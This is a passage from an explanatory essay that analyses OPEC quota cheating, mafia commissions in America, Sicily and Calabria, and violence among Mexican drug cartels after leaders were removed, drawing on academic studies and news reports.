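Colgan's figures on cheating are weaker evidence than they seem, because members could set low quotas expecting everyone to exceed them. Michael Levi noted in a post for the Council on Foreign Relations that Colgan accepts this. Levi found another of the tests more persuasive, which showed that changes in quotas explained less than 2% of the month-to-month changes in the nine members' output. Strikes and repairs also affect monthly output, and members may adjust before a quota formally changes, so the true link could be somewhat stronger.

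Colgan also found that countries' output grew about as fast in the five years after they joined OPEC as in the five years before. But most members joined before OPEC introduced quotas in 1982, so this comparison is weak evidence on whether quotas work.

For his last test, Colgan compared the share of proven reserves that 42 oil-producing countries extracted each year. OPEC members extracted about four percentage points less than the other countries. After he accounted for differences such as reserves per person and investment risk, the gap fell to about 0.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. Countries with large reserves and few people would probably extract slowly even without OPEC.

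Members other than Saudi Arabia still produced 6.6% less than Colgan's baseline model predicted, a shortfall equal to about 2% of the world market in 2009. The shortfall may be statistical noise, and Colgan doubted that so little oil could greatly affect the price. But if it is real, it is worth a lot of money, because with an elasticity of 0.2, removing 2% of supply would raise the price by about 10% until consumers and other producers adjusted.

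Other economists do find market power. Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2019), in *(Mis)Allocation, Market Power, and Global Oil Extraction*, compared the cost of producing the world's oil from 1970 to 2014 with what it would have cost if cheaper fields had produced first. They put the waste at $744 billion and attributed 14% to 22% of it to market power. Their result and Colgan's can both be right, because if Saudi Arabia alone held back cheap oil, the price would rise and costlier fields elsewhere would open, even if every other member ignored its quota. Colgan does not deny this, and he found weak evidence that Saudi Arabia extracts less than expected.

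James Smith (2005) looked at how often one member's output changes offset another's, and found more cooperation than Colgan did. Smith called OPEC "much more than a noncooperative oligopoly, but less than a frictionless cartel" (quoted in Colgan). The Cato Institute (2023), an American think tank that favours free markets, considers OPEC more of a political club. Colgan similarly argues that governments value membership for its prestige, and found that members host more foreign ambassadors than comparable countries do.

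Colgan's data end before Russia and its allies joined OPEC's cuts. It is harder to argue that each country would have made the 2017 cuts on its own, since several had just spent two years pumping freely. Quotas seem to restrain most members only weakly in ordinary times, while Saudi Arabia and occasionally a larger group hold back enough oil to affect prices.

### Paying back excess oil since 2024

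Since 2020, OPEC+ has asked members that overproduce to compensate by pumping below their quotas later. By July 2025, six countries had a backlog of 4.779 million barrels a day, the sum of their monthly excesses since January 2024, according to Argus Media's *Opec+ overproducers update compensation plans* (2025). That is an average excess of 252,000 barrels a day over 19 months, or about 145 million barrels in all.

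Kazakhstan had to compensate for 2.63 million of the 4.779 million barrels per day (bpd) of overproduction, and Iraq for 1.4 million, according to Interfax's *OPEC+ 'volunteers' must compensate 4.8 mln bpd of overproduction by July 2026* (2025). Russia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) each had to compensate for about 310,000 bpd, and Oman and Kuwait for the rest. Saudi Arabia had already made up for its own excess.

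Kazakhstan promised to hold back at most 35,000 barrels a day in any month of 2025, but 650,000 in June 2026. Delaying cuts benefits even a country that later makes them in full. If it pumps 200,000 barrels a day above its quota for a month at $70 a barrel, it earns about $420 million extra. If it then pumps 200,000 barrels a day below its quota for a month a year later, at the same price, it has in effect had a one-year, interest-free loan of $420 million, which saves it $21 million at 5% interest. A country that expects to renegotiate its promise can expect to gain more.

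The six countries planned compensation cuts for August to December 2025 that added up to about 1.2 million on the same measure. The backlog at the start of 2026 was 4.333 million, according to TASS's *OPEC+ states to compensate for 659,000-807,000 bpd of excess oil production* (2026). It had fallen by about 450,000, or 37% of the planned amount, although new overproduction or revised estimates may account for part of the difference. Some of the fall was accidental, since Kazakhstan met its quota in December only because drone attacks had disrupted its main export terminal, as ul-Haq and Hickin (2026) report in *OPEC's discipline sets tone for 2026*.

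*Four Opec+ producers plan to triple compensation cuts by June* (Gnana, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Kazakhstan raised its promised cut for June to 669,000 barrels a day, more than 40% of its target. The promise was hard to believe because Chevron had just completed a $48 billion project to expand the country's largest oil field. In February, Kazakhstan pumped about 130,000 barrels a day less than its target, but its schedule required it to pump at least 503,000 less. In March it exceeded its target again.

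The members did not finish by the June deadline, and that month they extended it to the end of December 2026, as Qazinform reported in *7 OPEC+ countries agree to raise oil output by 188,000 bpd* (2026). The IEA estimated that Kazakhstan was still producing about 8% above its quota in October, so its backlog was growing.

### Cheating and war in the 2026 figures

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which Gulf producers ship much of their oil. Halabi and colleagues give output just before and after the blockade. The targets were the same in both months, because OPEC+ had paused increases for the first quarter (Rigzone's *OPEC Receives Updated Compensation Plans from 4 Countries* gives the reason as seasonality). All figures are in millions of barrels a day:

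| Country | Target | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 10.10 | 10.88 | 7.00 |
| Iraq | 4.27 | 4.23 | 1.70 |
| UAE | 3.41 | 3.53 | 1.90 |
| Kuwait | 2.58 | 2.59 | 1.17 |
| Russia | 9.57 | 9.00 | 9.32 |
| Kazakhstan | 1.57 | 1.44 | 1.92 |
| All 18 countries with targets | 36.74 | 36.68 | 27.84 |

In March, the group was almost 9 million barrels a day below its target. An analyst at the consultancy Rystad Energy, in a report carried by The New Indian Express, attributed nearly all of the shortfall to the war rather than to restraint. Iraq cut its output by 60% because it could not export the oil, so the cut does not show whether it would otherwise have kept to its quota.

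Kazakhstan's excess production in March is much better evidence of cheating. Its main pipeline runs to the Black Sea, so the closure of Hormuz did not limit its exports, and the war had raised the price it could get for its oil. Its lower output in some other months is poor evidence of compliance, since drone strikes stopped loading at the pipeline's terminal again in July.

Total output in February almost matched the target, but some countries missed their individual targets by wide margins. Saudi Arabia produced 780,000 barrels a day more than its target, and Russia produced 570,000 fewer. The Saudis may have been moving oil out early in case of war, though output figures don't show their motive. Russia's shortfall may have been involuntary, because Ukrainian drones were hitting its oil facilities.

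OPEC+ kept raising its targets for much of 2026, but the increases were mostly nominal. In August, the seven remaining core members pumped 25 million barrels a day, about 5 million less than in February, according to Khaleej Times' *Opec+ set to keep November oil output targets steady, sources say* (2026). Most Gulf members were still well below their targets in early November, according to MEED's *Opec+ keeps December oil output targets steady* (2026). When a country cannot reach its target, raising the target makes it look more disciplined even though its output stays the same.

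### The UAE's exit

The UAE left both OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May 2026, after 59 years as an OPEC member. Qatar and Angola, both much smaller oil producers, had left earlier. The UAE said it could pump 4.85 million barrels a day, but its March target was 3.41 million, about 70% of that. Halabi and colleagues also mention long-standing disagreements with Saudi Arabia, including over Yemen and Sudan.

If the UAE pumped at full capacity in the peacetime market of the earlier example, the price would fall by about 7%, but the UAE would still earn about $76 million a day more than if it kept to its target, ignoring production costs. With an elasticity of 0.05, the gain would shrink to about $3 million a day. If Saudi Arabia responded with a price war that halved the price, the UAE would lose about $69 million a day. But in 2026 Saudi Arabia was struggling to export the oil it already pumped, so it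 could hardly flood the market. That may have made it a good time for the UAE to leave OPEC, though its stated reasons were its national interest and the need to respond to demand.

The UAE has left OPEC and no longer has a quota, so its higher output does not count as cheating. MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* reports that the country pumped 3.917 million barrels a day in September, based on OPEC's secondary sources. That was 15% more than in February and 470,000 barrels a day more than its old quota would have allowed. The IEA estimated 4.4 million. The state oil company disputed the data but offered no figures of its own.

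Analysts disagree about how much of the UAE's increase came from leaving OPEC. An analyst at Rystad Energy said leaving had clearly helped. Richard Bronze of the consultancy Energy Aspects gave more weight to the UAE's willingness to take risks and restart exports earlier than its neighbours. The other Gulf members of OPEC+, except Oman, were pumping below their quotas, so freedom from quotas would not have helped them export more, which supports Bronze's view. Leaving explains at most the UAE's output above its old quota, some of which it might have produced anyway by cheating.

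The IEA expects the UAE to produce more than 5 million barrels a day in 2027, according to Zawya's *UAE's post‑OPEC expansion push to lift oil output above 5mln bpd*. Iraq and Kazakhstan, the two largest overproducers, could also leave, but for now they are seeking higher quotas. On 29 November 2026, OPEC+ endorsed the capacity assessments but postponed its decision on 2027 output until 6 June, and some countries will keep arguing with the consultants until the end of March, according to Hürriyet Daily News's *OPEC+ delays output decision amid shipping cost concerns*. If Kazakhstan wins a higher baseline, its quota could rise enough to cover its current output.

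## Commissions that settle disputes between crime families

Mafia families have set up councils, usually called commissions. Much like OPEC, a commission can call its members to a meeting but has no force of its own to send against one that breaks a promise. The members command many armed men, but those men take orders from the separate families.

A boss can order his own men to pay a debt or end a quarrel, but he has no authority over members of another family. If a soldier (an ordinary member) of New York's Gambino family owes money to a Lucchese soldier, the Gambino boss may prefer to protect the debtor. Neither boss can overrule the other, so the dispute can easily reach a stalemate and turn violent.

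### A low profile as a shared asset

In *Cosa Nostra Courts*, Thompson (2022) studied how the American Cosa Nostra settled disputes between crime families, mostly using declassified FBI reports from 1959 to 1977. He argues that the organization's most valuable asset was its low profile, which let members plan crimes without attracting the police. All the members shared this asset, so a man who settled a quarrel with a gun suffered only a small part of the harm from the investigation that followed.

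Quarrels were common because members could not write down their deals, and many had joined because they were good at violence. In 1967, a Gambino soldier named Tommy Altamura asked permission to kill an associate, Tony Esperti, who would not stay away from part of Miami Beach. His superiors refused because there had been too many recent murders in Miami. Esperti then shot Altamura dead in front of six witnesses, and the family ordered two members to New York to explain themselves.

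Families tried to settle disputes before they reached a commission. A soldier with a complaint went first to his captain, who questioned witnesses and looked for a compromise. If that failed, the boss could hold a hearing, called a sit-down, where each man's captain usually argued his case. The boss considered intent, and he might excuse a man who robbed a fellow member without any way of knowing who the victim was. In Buffalo, Steve Magaddino ruled on a quarrel between loansharking partners within two days of hearing about it, while American state courts in 1956 took an average of six and a half months just to bring a non-jury case to trial.

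Members passed part of their illegal income up to the boss, and Thompson argues that this gave him a reason to judge fairly. If an investigation costs each of 100 members $10 in income and the boss takes 10%, he loses $100 while each member loses $9. He therefore wants a settlement that both sides of a dispute will accept, though he may still favour the man who earns him more.

A boss's share comes only from his own family's income, so he has no financial reason to care what its violence costs the others. Suppose a killing is worth 50 to the family that orders it, and the police crackdown that follows costs each of New York's five families 20 (the figures are invented). The family that ordered the killing gains 30, even though the five together lose 50. If every family orders one such killing a year, each gains 50 from its own killing and loses 100 from the five crackdowns. All of them would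 do better if the killings stopped, but a family that stopped alone would be 30 worse off. A council could deter the killings by threatening a penalty worth more than 30, or more than 60 if it would punish only half of the killings.

Thompson first argued that police attention explained these commissions better than the direct losses from fighting did. *The Industrial Organization of the Mafia* (Thompson 2024) includes both explanations. The later version is easier to defend, because a boss whose best earners are dying has a reason to want peace even if the police never notice the fighting.

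### The American, Sicilian and Calabrian councils

| | American Commission | Sicilian commission (Palermo) | 'Ndrangheta's Provincia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1931 | 1957 | 1991 |
| Members | In the 1960s, nine bosses, five of them from New York | Heads of districts, each usually made up of three neighbouring families | Representatives of three districts in the province of Reggio Calabria |
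| Killings | Approved the killing of a boss, but left most other killings to each family | Approved the killing of members and of officials | Heard disputes before clans could use weapons |
| Leaders | Recognized new bosses | Could remove a family's boss and appoint a temporary one | Recognized senior ranks and the heads of branches |
| Territory | Settled disputes between families over territory | Drew the boundaries of districts | Recognized new branches |
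| Enforcement | Gunmen from the families | Gunmen from the families | Gunmen from the clans |

After a war between New York mafiosi in 1930 and 1931, the families set up the American Commission to settle disputes between them and agreed to stay out of each other's territory. According to an FBI informant, newspaper coverage of the war caused such an uproar that the police told Joe Masseria, one of the leaders, to end the fighting or see everyone arrested.

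The Commission decided cases by majority vote, so when the five New York bosses agreed, they could outvote the other four. It also heard appeals against a boss's ruling. Angelo Bruno, the Philadelphia boss, was anxious to settle one dispute himself because he thought taking it to the Commission would make everyone involved look "ridiculous". Thompson thinks outside bosses could judge appeals more impartially because they took no income from the men involved. But they had their own alliances, and the Commission often split into two coalitions.

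The Commission could not reliably protect even its own members. In December 1985, John Gotti had the Gambino boss Paul Castellano killed without its approval and then took over the family. The bosses of two other families reportedly retaliated by ordering a car bombing, which killed Gotti's underboss but not Gotti. Gotti remained boss until he went to prison.

Tommaso Buscetta, a Sicilian who became a state witness after the murder of his relatives, described the Palermo commission to Judge Falcone in 1984. Before 1957, leading Sicilian mafiosi had met only occasionally and had relied entirely on their own families to carry out their decisions. Thompson connects the change to a 1956 American law that sharply raised sentences for drug trafficking. American families then encouraged the Sicilians to expand their heroin business, which made quarrels in Sicily more expensive. The timing fits this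 explanation, but Joseph Bonanno, a New York boss who had helped create the American Commission, visited Palermo in 1957 and may simply have recommended a system he already knew.

The 'Ndrangheta created a comparable council only after a war between its clans had killed about 700 people. Giacomo Lauro, the witness who described the exchange of hostages with Colombia, said the clans agreed in 1991 not to take up arms over a dispute until the new council had considered it. The Crimine investigation exposed the council in July 2010, when police arrested about 300 people in Calabria and northern Italy. Police had recorded members discussing the choice of an elderly man, Domenico Oppedisano, as its head. He looked after rules and ranks and had little say in the clans' businesses.

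The Provincia's power to recognize branches mattered as far away as Milan. Carmelo Novella, who led the 'Ndrangheta's branches in Lombardy, wanted to make them independent of Calabria, and gunmen killed him in July 2008. The Lombard branches later chose a leader whom Calabria accepted.

A council without soldiers of its own can enforce a ruling if most families expect the others to support the ruling. A boss who defies it may then have to fight several families at once, and he can no longer count on them to punish anyone who robs his men. But each family would rather let the others do the fighting, so a family stronger than any single rival can ignore the ruling if the rest hesitate.

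### Whether higher bodies reduce violence

In a 2014 study, Catino compared Cosa Nostra, the Camorra and the 'Ndrangheta using judicial and historical records, including figures on mafia murders and on killings of officials and other prominent people. He found that mafias with higher coordinating bodies had fewer feuds and ordinary murders but killed more officials. The Camorra, whose clans had no lasting council, fought frequent wars but rarely attacked senior state officials. He argues that a higher body can restrain fighting between families and also organize a joint campaign against the state.

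Three mafias are too few to separate the effect of a council from the effects of their other differences. Many Camorra clans are small and compete for the same crowded neighbourhoods. This could lead to more fighting and also make a council harder to maintain, even if a council would do little to reduce the fighting.

Comparing one mafia before and after it creates a council avoids much of this problem. Thompson cites Catino and other scholars who report that 'Ndrangheta feuds fell sharply after 1991. But clans are most likely to set up a council when a war is at its worst, and a war that has killed 700 people will probably die down anyway. An earlier 'Ndrangheta war ended after 233 murders without a council. Lauro claimed that all the wars in the province of Reggio Calabria had ended by September 1991, but the San Luca feud, in the same province, began that year and led to the six murders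 in Duisburg in 2007.

Thompson also compares murder rates. Mafia murders averaged 0.43 a year per 100,000 people in New York City from 1970 to 2003, and 2.6 in Calabria from 1983 to 2012. Calabria's rate was six times New York's, but New York had nearly four times as many people, so the rates work out at roughly 32 murders a year in New York and 52 in Calabria. Over 30 years, Calabria's total would be about 1,560, including some 700 from the war that ended in 1991. Without those deaths and the six or so years of the war, Calabria averages about 36 murders a year, close to New York's 32.

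Leaving out the war is unfair to Thompson, since preventing wars is one of a council's main purposes. Still, the calculation suggests that much of the difference comes from one war rather than constant feuding. The Calabrian figures also cover about two decades when the Provincia already existed, so they don't describe a mafia without a council.

The evidence on violence against officials is also mixed. Catino's count of at least 231 killings of officials and other prominent people by the Sicilian Mafia goes back to the nineteenth century, long before the Mafia had a commission. The American Cosa Nostra had a commission and banned such killings. In 1935, it killed the bootlegger Dutch Schultz because he was planning to murder the prosecutor Thomas Dewey. A commission probably makes a campaign against officials easier to organize, but whether it orders one depends on who controls it and how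 they expect the state to respond.

### The breakdown of the early 1960s

The Palermo commission failed its first serious test within about five years. In 1962, several mafiosi who had invested in a heroin shipment received less money than they expected. They suspected Calcedonio Di Pisa, who had handled the deal, of keeping some of it. The commission cleared him, but the brothers Angelo and Salvatore La Barbera, who led a powerful Palermo faction, rejected the verdict.

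Gunmen killed Di Pisa that December. The La Barberas were the obvious suspects, and Salvatore disappeared within weeks. According to Buscetta, the real killer was another boss, Michele Cavataio, who wanted the other families to blame the brothers and destroy them. If so, the commission had the same problem as the firms in Green and Porter's model, which could not tell cheating from bad luck, and it also faced an enemy producing false evidence.

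On 30 June 1963, a car bomb in the Palermo suburb of Ciaculli killed seven police officers and soldiers. The police then arrested well over a thousand people, including many who had taken no part in the fighting, and the commission dissolved.

### How the Corleonesi captured the commission

Mafiosi rebuilt the commission in the 1970s. The Corleonesi, a faction from the town of Corleone, led first by Luciano Leggio and later by Totò Riina, gradually took it over. They secretly won allies inside other families, and in the late 1970s they got the commission's head, Gaetano Badalamenti, expelled from Cosa Nostra. His replacement, Michele Greco, was on their side.

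Riina also changed who could vote. A Carabinieri colonel quoted in OCCRP's *Italy Arrests 25, Including Cosa Nostra “Mistress”* (2017) said Riina had split one Palermo district into two, Resuttana and San Lorenzo, to get two votes when Cosa Nostra elected its overall boss. If a faction controls four of eight districts, each with one vote, it can only tie. If it splits one of its districts in two, it has five votes out of nine and wins without persuading any opponents. Iraq is trying something similar when it lobbies for a higher OPEC baseline.

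Controlling the commission let the Corleonesi use its rule on killings against their rivals. A rival who followed the rule had to tell his enemies whom he wanted to kill and then wait for their permission. The Corleonesi could approve their own killings, or kill first and deny it, as they did with some officials in the 1970s. Obeying the commission therefore left the other families less prepared.

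In April 1981, gunmen killed Stefano Bontate, one of the most powerful bosses in Palermo, and less than three weeks later they killed his ally Salvatore Inzerillo. The Corleonesi and their allies then killed hundreds of people, often with help from members of the victims' own families. The commission survived, but its members now owed their positions to Riina and could hardly restrain him. In 1992, it backed the murders of the judges Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino. The state responded by sending soldiers to Sicily and imposing much harsher prison conditions on mafia bosses of every faction.

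### Attempts to rebuild the Palermo commission

After police arrested Riina in January 1993, the commission gradually stopped working as a full council. In December 2008, police arrested dozens of people to stop an attempt to revive it. In 2018, district bosses met at Baida, on the edge of Palermo. That December, police arrested 46 people, including Settimo Mineo, a jeweller of about 80 whom they accused of being the new head.

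Two of the bosses who had attended the meeting soon began to cooperate with prosecutors. Such a meeting lets bosses decide together, but each of them can later testify against all the others. *Stangata per i boss di Pagliarelli e Porta Nuova* (Lo Verso, 2026) reports that a court convicted more of the defendants in July 2026. Many others' convictions were already final, including that of Calogero Lo Piccolo, a son of the boss who was carrying the mafia's ten rules in his briefcase.

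In February 2025, police in Palermo arrested 181 suspects in another operation against attempts to rebuild the commission. ANSA's *Police arrest 181 in huge Cosa Nostra op in Palermo* (2025) reported that imprisoned bosses had used smuggled encrypted phones to arrange drug deals and meetings between other members. According to the BBC's *Italian police arrest 181 in bid to stop Mafia rebuilding in Sicily*, investigators said mafiosi no longer needed to meet in person. Palermo's chief prosecutor, Maurizio de Lucia, said Cosa Nostra knew it needed a commission to become strong again but could not create one, so it was using phones to connect the districts.

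Phones can help bosses arrange a shipment, but they don't create a recognized body whose verdict a losing family has to accept. They also don't fix the shortage of good members that veteran mafiosi complained about in intercepted calls, according to the research organization Global Initiative (2025). In November 2026, a court convicted more than 60 people in the part of the case concerning the Porta Nuova district, according to Lo Verso's *Mafia, stangata a Porta Nuova* (2026).

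Later investigations suggest that individual districts and families still function. In April 2026, police detained 32 people after investigating the new hierarchy of the Brancaccio district (Avvenire, *Mafia, blitz a Palermo per estorsioni e droga*, 2026). In June, they arrested 13 more in a case about two families in the Resuttana district. Investigators said those families' bosses could still settle internal disputes (TP24, *Mafia a Palermo, arrestato il boss ergastolano Raffaele Galatolo*, 2026). But *Associazionismo antiracket in ritirata e poche denunce* (Cataldo, 2026), a report on the findings of Sicily's regional anti-mafia committee, describes a mafia without an overall leader.

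A gang from Palermo's Zen neighbourhood began firing Kalashnikovs at shops and other businesses at night in November 2025 to extort money from their owners. Police arrested 15 suspected members in July 2026, and Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni travelled to Palermo that day to lead a meeting on public security, according to ABC Color's *Arrestados 15 miembros de la 'banda del Kalashnikov'* (2026). Any extra policing would affect every clan in the city, even though the gang kept the money it extorted.

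## Broken alliances and removed leaders in Mexico's drug cartels

Mexico's drug traffickers have often formed alliances, but none has produced a council as lasting as those of the Sicilian and American Mafias. The alliances depended on a few leaders who came from the same places, had married into each other's families or had worked together for years. When one of those leaders died or went to prison, the others had to decide whether to trust his successor to keep his promises, and several times they went to war instead.

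### From the Guadalajara network to the Federation

In the early 1980s, traffickers based in Guadalajara shipped much of Mexico's marijuana and heroin and were starting to move Colombian cocaine. One of their leaders, Miguel Ángel Félix Gallardo, knew the Colombian suppliers and the smugglers along the border. Officers of the federal secret police sold protection to the network. In 1985, members of the network murdered Enrique Camarena, an agent of the US Drug Enforcement Administration. Under American pressure, the Mexican government closed the secret police agency and arrested two of the network's three main leaders. Police arrested the third, Félix Gallardo, in April 1989.

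Félix Gallardo's associates then worked separate parts of the border. The Arellano Félix family had Tijuana and the Carrillo Fuentes family had Ciudad Juárez, while Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán and Ismael "El Mayo" Zambada were among those who worked from Sinaloa. The usual account is that Félix Gallardo drew these boundaries, but he denied it and said a federal police commander had. Neither man could enforce them for long, since Félix Gallardo was in prison and the commander fled to the United States in 1993. By then the Tijuana and Sinaloa groups were at war. The growing drug trade also gave them more to fight over, according to Mexico Daily Post's *Criminal Violence in Mexico* (2026).

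Guzmán escaped from prison in 2001 and helped build a new alliance, usually called the Federation, with Zambada, the Beltrán Leyva brothers and the Carrillo Fuentes family. Its members shared routes, bribed officials together and had common enemies in Tijuana and on the Gulf coast. Several also had family ties. In September 2004, gunmen killed Rodolfo Carrillo Fuentes in Culiacán, the capital of Sinaloa, and many people blamed Guzmán. On December 31, a prisoner shot and killed Guzmán's brother. The Carrillo Fuentes family's Juárez group left the alliance, and by 2008 the two sides were fighting over Ciudad Juárez. *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (Calderón, Robles and colleagues, 2015) reports that the city had 6,437 drug-related homicides between December 2006 and the end of 2010, a fifth of the national total.

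In January 2008, soldiers arrested Alfredo Beltrán Leyva. His brothers suspected that Guzmán had betrayed him, and Guzmán had no way to prove that he hadn't. Within months, gunmen had killed one of Guzmán's sons and the former allies were at war. In December 2009, marines killed Alfredo's brother Arturo, the family's most powerful member, and his men split into rival groups. openDemocracy's *Mexico's everyday war* traces the fragmentation of organized crime in the state of Guerrero to Arturo's death.

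### The war inside the Sinaloa Cartel

Zambada and the Guzmán family stayed partners for longer. El Español's *Sinaloa, dos años bajo el fuego* (2026) describes a balance that let Sinaloa's big trafficking families coexist for decades. After Guzmán was arrested for the last time in 2016 and extradited, his sons, known as Los Chapitos, fought a rival faction for control of the cartel, according to *Crime in Pieces* by the conflict research organization Crisis Group. The partnership with Zambada nevertheless lasted until 25 July 2024, when one of the sons, Joaquín Guzmán López, seized him and took him to the United States, where authorities arrested him.

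Open fighting began on 9 September. The kidnapping had removed a man whom both sides were used to dealing with, and it had also shown Zambada's followers that the Guzmáns would break a promise when it suited them. W Radio's *Violencia no suelta a Sinaloa; suman más de 3 mil 700 homicidios* (2026) gives official figures for the state:

| January to October | Homicide victims in Sinaloa |
|---|---|
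| 2022 | 422 |
| 2023 | 477 |
| 2024 | 684 |
| 2025 | 1,471 |
| 2026 | 1,277 |

In the 27 months after the kidnapping, 3,718 people were murdered in Sinaloa, compared with 1,210 in the 27 months before. October 2026 was the worst month since June 2025, so the war was not dying down. The local newspaper Noroeste's *Informe diario* (2026) gives a higher count, 4,289 homicides between 9 September 2024 and 26 November 2026. It runs a few weeks later and includes deaths missing from the state prosecutor's reports to the federal government. On 26 November, for example, the newspaper counted nine homicides and the prosecutor reported six. It also counted 4,662 abductions, and some of those victims are probably dead too.

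At one point the government had more than 11,000 soldiers and National Guard members in Sinaloa. They concentrated on Culiacán, and the factions moved their fighting south. Violent incidents doubled in Mazatlán and rose fivefold in Escuinapa, according to Infobae's *Más soldados, igual violencia* (2026).

### Why the loss of a leader can start a war

Suppose two groups share a smuggling corridor that will earn 1,000 over the years they care about (the figures are invented). A war would cost each group 150, and the winner would take the whole corridor. While the groups are evenly matched, each expects 500 − 150 = 350 from fighting, so both prefer to split the corridor equally and get 500 each. Then police arrest one group's leader. Until that group replaces its leader, its rival has an 80% chance of winning a war, so the rival expects 800 − 150 = 650 from fighting, which is more than the 500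 it gets from sharing.

The weakened group could try to buy peace with a larger share of the income. But suppose it will have recovered by the time the corridor has earned 100. Even if it hands over all 100 and the two groups then split the remaining 900 equally, the rival gets only 100 + 450, or 550. The weakened group can promise more later, but its rival knows it will have little reason to pay once it is strong again, so the rival does better to attack at once. If a quick, orderly succession had kept the rival's chance of winning down to 65%, fighting would have been worth only 500 and the rival would have kept the peace.

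Calderón and colleagues borrow this kind of reasoning from research on war between states. They add that lieutenants may fight each other for the vacant post. Local cells may also stop taking orders and turn to kidnapping and extortion, which a senior leader had restrained to protect the drug trade.

Hunting leaders also shortens the time the remaining ones can expect to stay in power. In March 2009, the government published a list of its 37 most wanted traffickers, and by January 2011 it had captured or killed 20 of them. A man on the list therefore faced about a 3.5% risk of capture or death each month, or 35% a year. This risk would hardly affect his decision whether to betray his allies if they could retaliate within a month. But if retaliation took a year to organize, his discount factor would be about 0.65 even before interest, barely above the 0.6 that the two drug sellers in the first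 section needed.

Removing leaders can make bosses more shortsighted and more likely to break peaceful agreements, without doing much to disrupt the drug trade, according to research in the *American Political Science Review* cited by García-Ponce (2026) in *El Mencho's Death and the Kingpin Strategy Paradox*.

### Whether removals cause the violence

Police often catch leaders where violence is already rising, because governments send troops to violent places and infighting in a gang produces informers. Poiré and Martínez argued in 2011 that existing turf wars, rather than government action, explained the jumps in violence. This objection is serious because if homicides in a town were already growing by 5% a month, they would be 34% higher six months later without any arrest.

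Calderón and colleagues tried to separate the two. They listed 18 leaders and 119 lieutenants whom the government captured or killed in 73 municipalities between December 2006 and December 2010. The government's figures for drug-related killings began only in December 2006, so they also used death certificates to count homicides of men aged 15 to 39, the group whose homicides tracked the official series most closely.

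They then made two comparisons. One used only municipalities where a leader was captured, and relied on the captures having happened at different times. The other compared each of these municipalities with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of municipalities without a capture. They chose the weights so that homicides in the mix had followed the same path over the five and a half years before the capture. If homicides had been growing by 5% a month in a municipality before the capture, they would have been growing in the mix too.

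In the six months after a leader's removal, homicides of young men in the same municipality were 31% higher by the first method and 36.5% higher by the second. Homicides in the rest of the population were 34% higher by both. After six months, the increase there was no longer statistically clear. In neighbouring municipalities, however, homicides in the rest of the population were 30% to 34% higher between six and twelve months after the removal. Removing a lieutenant had no clear effect on homicides in the municipality where it happened.

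The estimates for leaders are less precise than they look. The first method uses only 13 municipalities, and the 95% confidence interval around its 31% estimate runs from about 4% to 66%. Matching on past homicides also can't detect a split that had begun inside a gang but had not yet led to killings. *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, reports that a check using the original data and code reproduced 13 of 15 claims. This is reassuring about the calculations, but it doesn't test whether the comparison places were good ones.

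Lindo and Padilla-Romo (2015), in *Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence*, also used the timing of captures, together with records of where each cartel operated. They found a large and lasting rise in homicides where the capture took place. Most of the rise was among working-age men, while domestic violence and infant mortality did not change, which makes a general decline in these towns a less likely explanation.

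Close elections offer a cleaner comparison. In *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, Dell (2015) compared towns where the PAN, the party of President Felipe Calderón, who had launched the crackdown, narrowly won or narrowly lost mayoral races from 2007 to 2010. The two groups should be similar on average, including in their earlier trends in violence, and Dell confirmed that their characteristics and trends were similar before the vote. After a PAN mayor took office, a town had 27 to 33 more drug-related homicides a year per 100,000 people than towns where the party narrowly lost, or about 15 more in a town of 50,000.

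More than 85% of drug-related violence consisted of traffickers killing each other, and the increase was concentrated in places valuable to them. Dell concludes that rivals were attacking groups the crackdown had weakened, which fits the corridor example. But the elections changed how hard the authorities fought traffickers in general, so her figures don't isolate the effect of losing a leader.

The effect of removing a leader may also depend on his rank and on whether he is arrested or killed. Phillips (2015), in *How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?*, found that violence fell briefly after some removals and rose in the longer term as groups fragmented. The brief fall followed arrests but not killings, and the removal of mid-level leaders but not top ones. García-Ponce suggests that an arrested boss can still influence his men from prison, whereas a death leaves the post empty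 at once. Phillips's results are associations, though, and police may find it easier to capture a leader alive when his group is already less violent.

### Counting the groups

According to Dell, Mexico had six major trafficking organizations at the end of 2006. Crisis Group counted at least 543 armed groups that operated at some point between mid-2009 and late 2020. The two figures are not comparable, because the larger one includes local gangs and combines groups that may never have existed at the same time. *Crisis Group Identifies 198 Narco Groups* (Martinez, 2020) reports an earlier, smaller count.

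Crisis Group built its data by downloading posts from "narcoblogs", anonymous websites about the drug war, and using software to find possible group names, which researchers then checked by hand. Anonymous writers can report things that newspaper journalists are too frightened to publish. But this method may count a renamed gang as a new one and miss gangs that avoid publicity. The cartels have almost certainly fragmented considerably, but the count can't show how much of this came from removing leaders.

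### When officials enforced the peace

Some scholars emphasize the loss of official protection more than the loss of leaders. The Institutional Revolutionary Party, or PRI, governed Mexico for most of the twentieth century. The political scientists Richard Snyder and Angélica Durán-Martínez argued in 2009 that officials under its rule could sell traffickers reliable protection, which helped limit violence. An official who protects two groups can act as a third-party enforcer by threatening to arrest members of whichever group attacks the other. The political scientist Beatriz Magaloni, one of Calderón's co-authors, says in East Idaho News' *Mexican Government's War on Drugs Tied to Increase in Homicides* that high-level national politicians loosely controlled all the cartels in the early 1990s.

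Guillermo Trejo and Sandra Ley argue that this protection broke down as opposition parties won state governments, beginning with Baja California in 1989. New governors replaced police commanders and prosecutors, so traffickers could no longer count on old deals and built private armies to defend themselves. Protection also became harder to buy when different parties held different offices. If a group needs protection from a mayor, a governor and a federal commander, and each independently keeps their word 90% of the time, all three will keep it only about 73% of the time.

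This explains why agreements became fragile before President Calderón took office, but it does not easily explain why the sharp national rise in homicides came after 2007, when the PRI had lost the presidency in 2000. A weak alliance may last for years until an arrest gives its members a reason to fight, so both explanations can be right.

Officials may still keep the peace in some places. Some security officers and criminal leaders told Crisis Group of an understanding with military commanders that let criminal groups profit and expand as long as they limited open violence. But a commander can move to another post, and his successor may not honour an arrangement that nobody can admit to.

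### Cocaine prices and local rackets

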